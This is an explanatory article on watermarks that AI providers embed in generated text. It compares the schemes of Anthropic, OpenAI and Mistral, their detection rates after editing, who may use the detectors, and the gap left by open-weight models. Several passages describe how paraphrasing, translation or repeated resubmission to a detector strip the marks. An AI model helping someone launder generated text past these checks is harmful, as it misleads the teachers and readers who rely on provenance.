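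Claude's watermark applies in every country, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic said it had no durable way to limit the mark by region. This puzzled the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who pointed out that the method works while the model generates text and needs no retraining, so a company could switch it on for EU users alone. Someone then suggested to him that the law also covers output used in the EU, wherever it was generated. OpenAI has since shown that a regional switch is possible, but this doesn't settle whether the law covers that output.

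Anthropic describes how editing affects its watermark but gives no detection rates. It says light editing probably leaves some of the mark, and a complete rewrite that replaces every word removes it. According to its help page, heavy editing, paraphrase, translation or mixing with other writing can also make the mark undetectable. These descriptions agree with the experiments on the green-list scheme and SynthID-Text, but they don't settle whether the mark can be detected after someone has changed a fifth or a third of the words, the case teachers and editors care about most.

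Anthropic also argues that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text still counts as AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but not if a second model did, because no human chose any of the words. The watermark is lost in both cases.

The opposite error affects people who wrote their own text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the case of press officers who draft a release themselves and use Claude to tidy, format or translate it. A release that Claude translates carries the full mark, like the student's translated essay. If Claude writes the release and another company's translator puts it into French, the French version carries none of Claude's mark. Both results correctly reflect which model chose the final words, which is all the watermark can show.

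### ChatGPT: textGrain, used in the EU

OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, would begin marking eligible text for users in the EU over the following weeks, but would not mark text by default elsewhere. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can turn on the watermark in any country, but it is off by default.

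The absence of OpenAI's mark is therefore weak evidence that a text didn't come from an OpenAI model, even if the text is unedited. An essay from ChatGPT in Canada would normally have no mark, and neither would text from a German company's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model if its developers had left the option off.

The method is called textGrain. Xiang Li, the first author of its technical report, explained it to the newspaper China Science Daily with a weather example, in Fan Xiaoli's *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to continue a sentence with "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over keys, each word still has a 50% chance. With one key fixed, though, the word made likelier by that key appears 70% of the time, against 50% in unmarked text. In a passage with 100 such choices,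 about 70 would match the key instead of 50, which is four standard deviations above chance.

The 70% also has a cost. A free choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of one bit, while a 70:30 choice has

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}.$$

The key has removed about 0.12 bits of entropy from the model's choice. In some earlier schemes, the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so no entropy is left and a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer. textGrain measures the entropy lost and keeps it within a set limit. A higher limit gives a stronger signal but less varied answers.

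OpenAI found no practically significant loss of quality in its Astra model with the watermark on. Li told Fan that the method should work in any language, but that OpenAI had tuned the settings for English and would need new ones for Chinese.

### What OpenAI's figures imply about editing

At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics because a derivation leaves little choice of words. The 200-token figure is the relevant one for the Code's minimum length, and it means the detector misses about one in five such passages even when nobody has edited them.

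A separate test replaced words with synonyms in 400-token passages. Fan reports that the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced and to 17% when 25% were. The 80% rate is for short passages, so the drop to 17% should not be measured from it.

The table uses these rates to estimate roughly how much of the signal remained after each edit. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, with the same spread for marked and unmarked text. The last column shows the detection rate the same scores would give with a stricter threshold.

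| Words replaced | Detected at 1% FPR | Implied average score | Share of signal left | Estimated detection at 0.2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 3.7 | 100% | 80% |
| 10% | 66% | 2.7 | 73% | 44% |
| 25% | 17% | 1.4 | 37% | 7% |

If each position's evidence depends on three tokens, then by the reasoning of the dilution example, 73% of positions should keep their evidence after a 10% change and 42% after a 25% change. If it depends on four, the shares are 66% and 32%. OpenAI's results fall between these two sets of figures, so its watermark seems to behave as if each position depended on three or four tokens. In SynthID-Text's published experiments, each position depended on five tokens, which would leave 24% of positions with their evidence after a 25% change. The comparison is rough, because one synonym can replace several tokens and the bell-curve assumption is only approximate.

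Longer texts would recover some of the loss. By the same formula, a passage with a quarter of its words replaced would need about 3,000 tokens, or over 2,000 words, to get back to a 92% detection rate. This estimate is probably too low. The formula predicts that doubling an unedited passage from 200 to 400 tokens should have raised detection from 80% to about 98%, but OpenAI measured 95%. Some passages probably allow so little choice of words that extra length helps them less.

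If the 100 AI essays in the earlier example of 1,000 were watermarked ChatGPT texts of about 400 tokens, replacing a quarter of their words would raise the share of flags that are wrong from about 9% to about a third.

Synonym replacement is a good controlled laboratory test, but few people edit like that. A student who rewrote only the introduction would damage the watermark much less with the same number of changes, and a paraphrasing program would probably damage it more. OpenAI acknowledges that rewording, translation and cropping can all cause missed detections, and that strong results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use. Li expects the watermark to catch mainly people who copy and paste without changing anything, and to do little against carefully reworked text.

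### Each company's comparison favours its own method

OpenAI said that textGrain matched or exceeded the other approaches it had tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison in OpenAI's documents. Two months later, on 2 December, the French company Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), in which its own method outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal-2 (*TextSeal2*, 2026). Mistral detected between 91% and 95% of watermarked 256-token outputs at an FPR target of 0.1%, ten times stricter than OpenAI's.

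Mistral's watermark rests on a technique called the Gumbel-max trick. For every candidate token $v$, the software computes a number $u_v$ between 0 and 1 from the secret key and the preceding tokens, and the model writes the token with the largest value of

$$\log p_v - \log(-\log u_v),$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. If the $u_v$ were truly random, each token would win exactly as often as its probability says, so the method doesn't distort individual choices. But the winners tend to have high values of $u_v$, and a detector with the key can recompute those values and check.

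Used alone, this trick always produces the same next word from the same key and preceding words, which is the repetition problem that OpenAI's entropy budget addresses. To avoid this, Mistral holds several sets of keys and picks one at random for each request. More sets tend to make answers more varied but detection somewhat weaker, because the detector has to try every set and correct for the extra tries. Mistral compared the methods fairly, at a similar loss of variety.

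Mistral's results and OpenAI's don't strictly contradict each other, because the two companies used different models and texts, and possibly different settings for each other's schemes. Each company also knows best how to tune its own method, so neither ranking is a good substitute for an independent test. Mistral's headline rates are for complete, unedited outputs, and a lead there may not carry over to edited text. A scheme that hashes fewer preceding tokens could start with a weaker signal but retain more of it after editing.

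The error rate calculation also needs checking. Mistral's detector gives a conservative p-value, an upper bound on the probability that unmarked text would score so high by chance, and the company had its mathematical guarantees checked by computer. That is better than a threshold fitted to a sample of human text. Mistral would still have to check whether any of its keys are unlucky, like those Dao and colleagues found in other schemes.

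*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), a paper from outside OpenAI published in the same month as OpenAI's announcement, examines whether detectors that add up a score for each token can still be optimal for textGrain. OpenAI also plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outsiders watermark their own texts, edit them in realistic ways and count how many the detector misses. They still couldn't measure how often OpenAI's own key matches human writing by chance without access to that key or OpenAI's detector.

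### Who is allowed to check

Most readers have no way to check for any of these text watermarks. Stellman (2026) complained about this in late November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and for some companies that have to check their own output. OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use its detector, but anyone can use its verification tool for images and audio (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

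The main argument for keeping the text detectors private is that a public one would help people remove the watermark. Li points out that someone could keep rewording a text and resubmitting it until the detector found nothing. Choosing low-scoring rewrites this way nearly defeated the green-list scheme in tests by Sadasivan and colleagues. OpenAI also cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives, which could lead people to misread the results.

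Restricting access also means that a student accused because of a watermark can't check the result, and a journalist outside the approved group has to rely on the company. Limiting the number of queries would reduce the risk of open access without excluding everyone. Li thinks any wider release would need such limits, along with rules for who may use the detector and how to interpret its results. The restriction is easier to defend while the detectors are new than it would be if universities used them to discipline students.

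Even the approved users get little information. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. It doesn't identify who generated the text or reveal the conversation, which protects privacy. It also can't measure how much of the text the model wrote. Anthropic's mark carries no personal information either.

### One key for each company

Each provider uses its own key and often its own method, so a teacher checking an essay for any of the common watermarks would have to query every company. Puccetti proposes a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that would look for signed metadata and, if it found none, pass the text to each participating provider's detector. A looser version would use several trusted third parties instead. Both need the companies to agree, and Puccetti found that no marking method can meet the Act's interoperability requirement without such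 agreement.

A shared verifier would also combine the companies' false positives. If five detectors each flag 1% of human texts, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will flag a given human text with probability $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9%. To keep the total near 1%, each detector could flag only about 0.2% of human texts. The last column of the table shows the estimated effect of this stricter threshold on OpenAI's detector. Detection of unedited 400-token passages would fall from 92% to about 80%, and with 10% of the words replaced it would fall from 66% to about 44%. Better methods would lose less detection. The companies could also report p-values instead of verdicts, so that the verifier could set one threshold for the whole search.

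China's rules instead require providers to put labels in the metadata of generated files, as Fan explains. Such a label remains when someone rewrites the text inside the file, but is lost when someone copies the text out. A watermark survives copying, but rewriting weakens it, so copying the text out and rewriting it defeats both marks.

### Models that carry no mark

Open-weight models are the largest gap in this arrangement. Their developers publish the trained weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. Google's, OpenAI's and Mistral's watermarks all act when the software picks the next word, and people who run a model themselves control that software and can leave the watermark out. Mistral can mark the text its own servers produce, but the weights people download don't include that kind of watermark.

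A developer could instead try to build a mark into the weights, as GaussMark does. Puccetti notes that individuals can change an open model's behaviour by retraining it on fairly small amounts of data. Such retraining might weaken the mark, by accident or on purpose. Puccetti also considers several open models comparable in performance to closed ones, so a user loses little performance by choosing one.

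The same models can remove watermarks from the marked services' text. Raschka observed that moderate to heavy rephrasing by a model without a watermark would remove Claude's mark but might make the writing worse, because whoever does it doesn't know which words carry the signal and has to change many of them. Better open models reduce that loss of quality.
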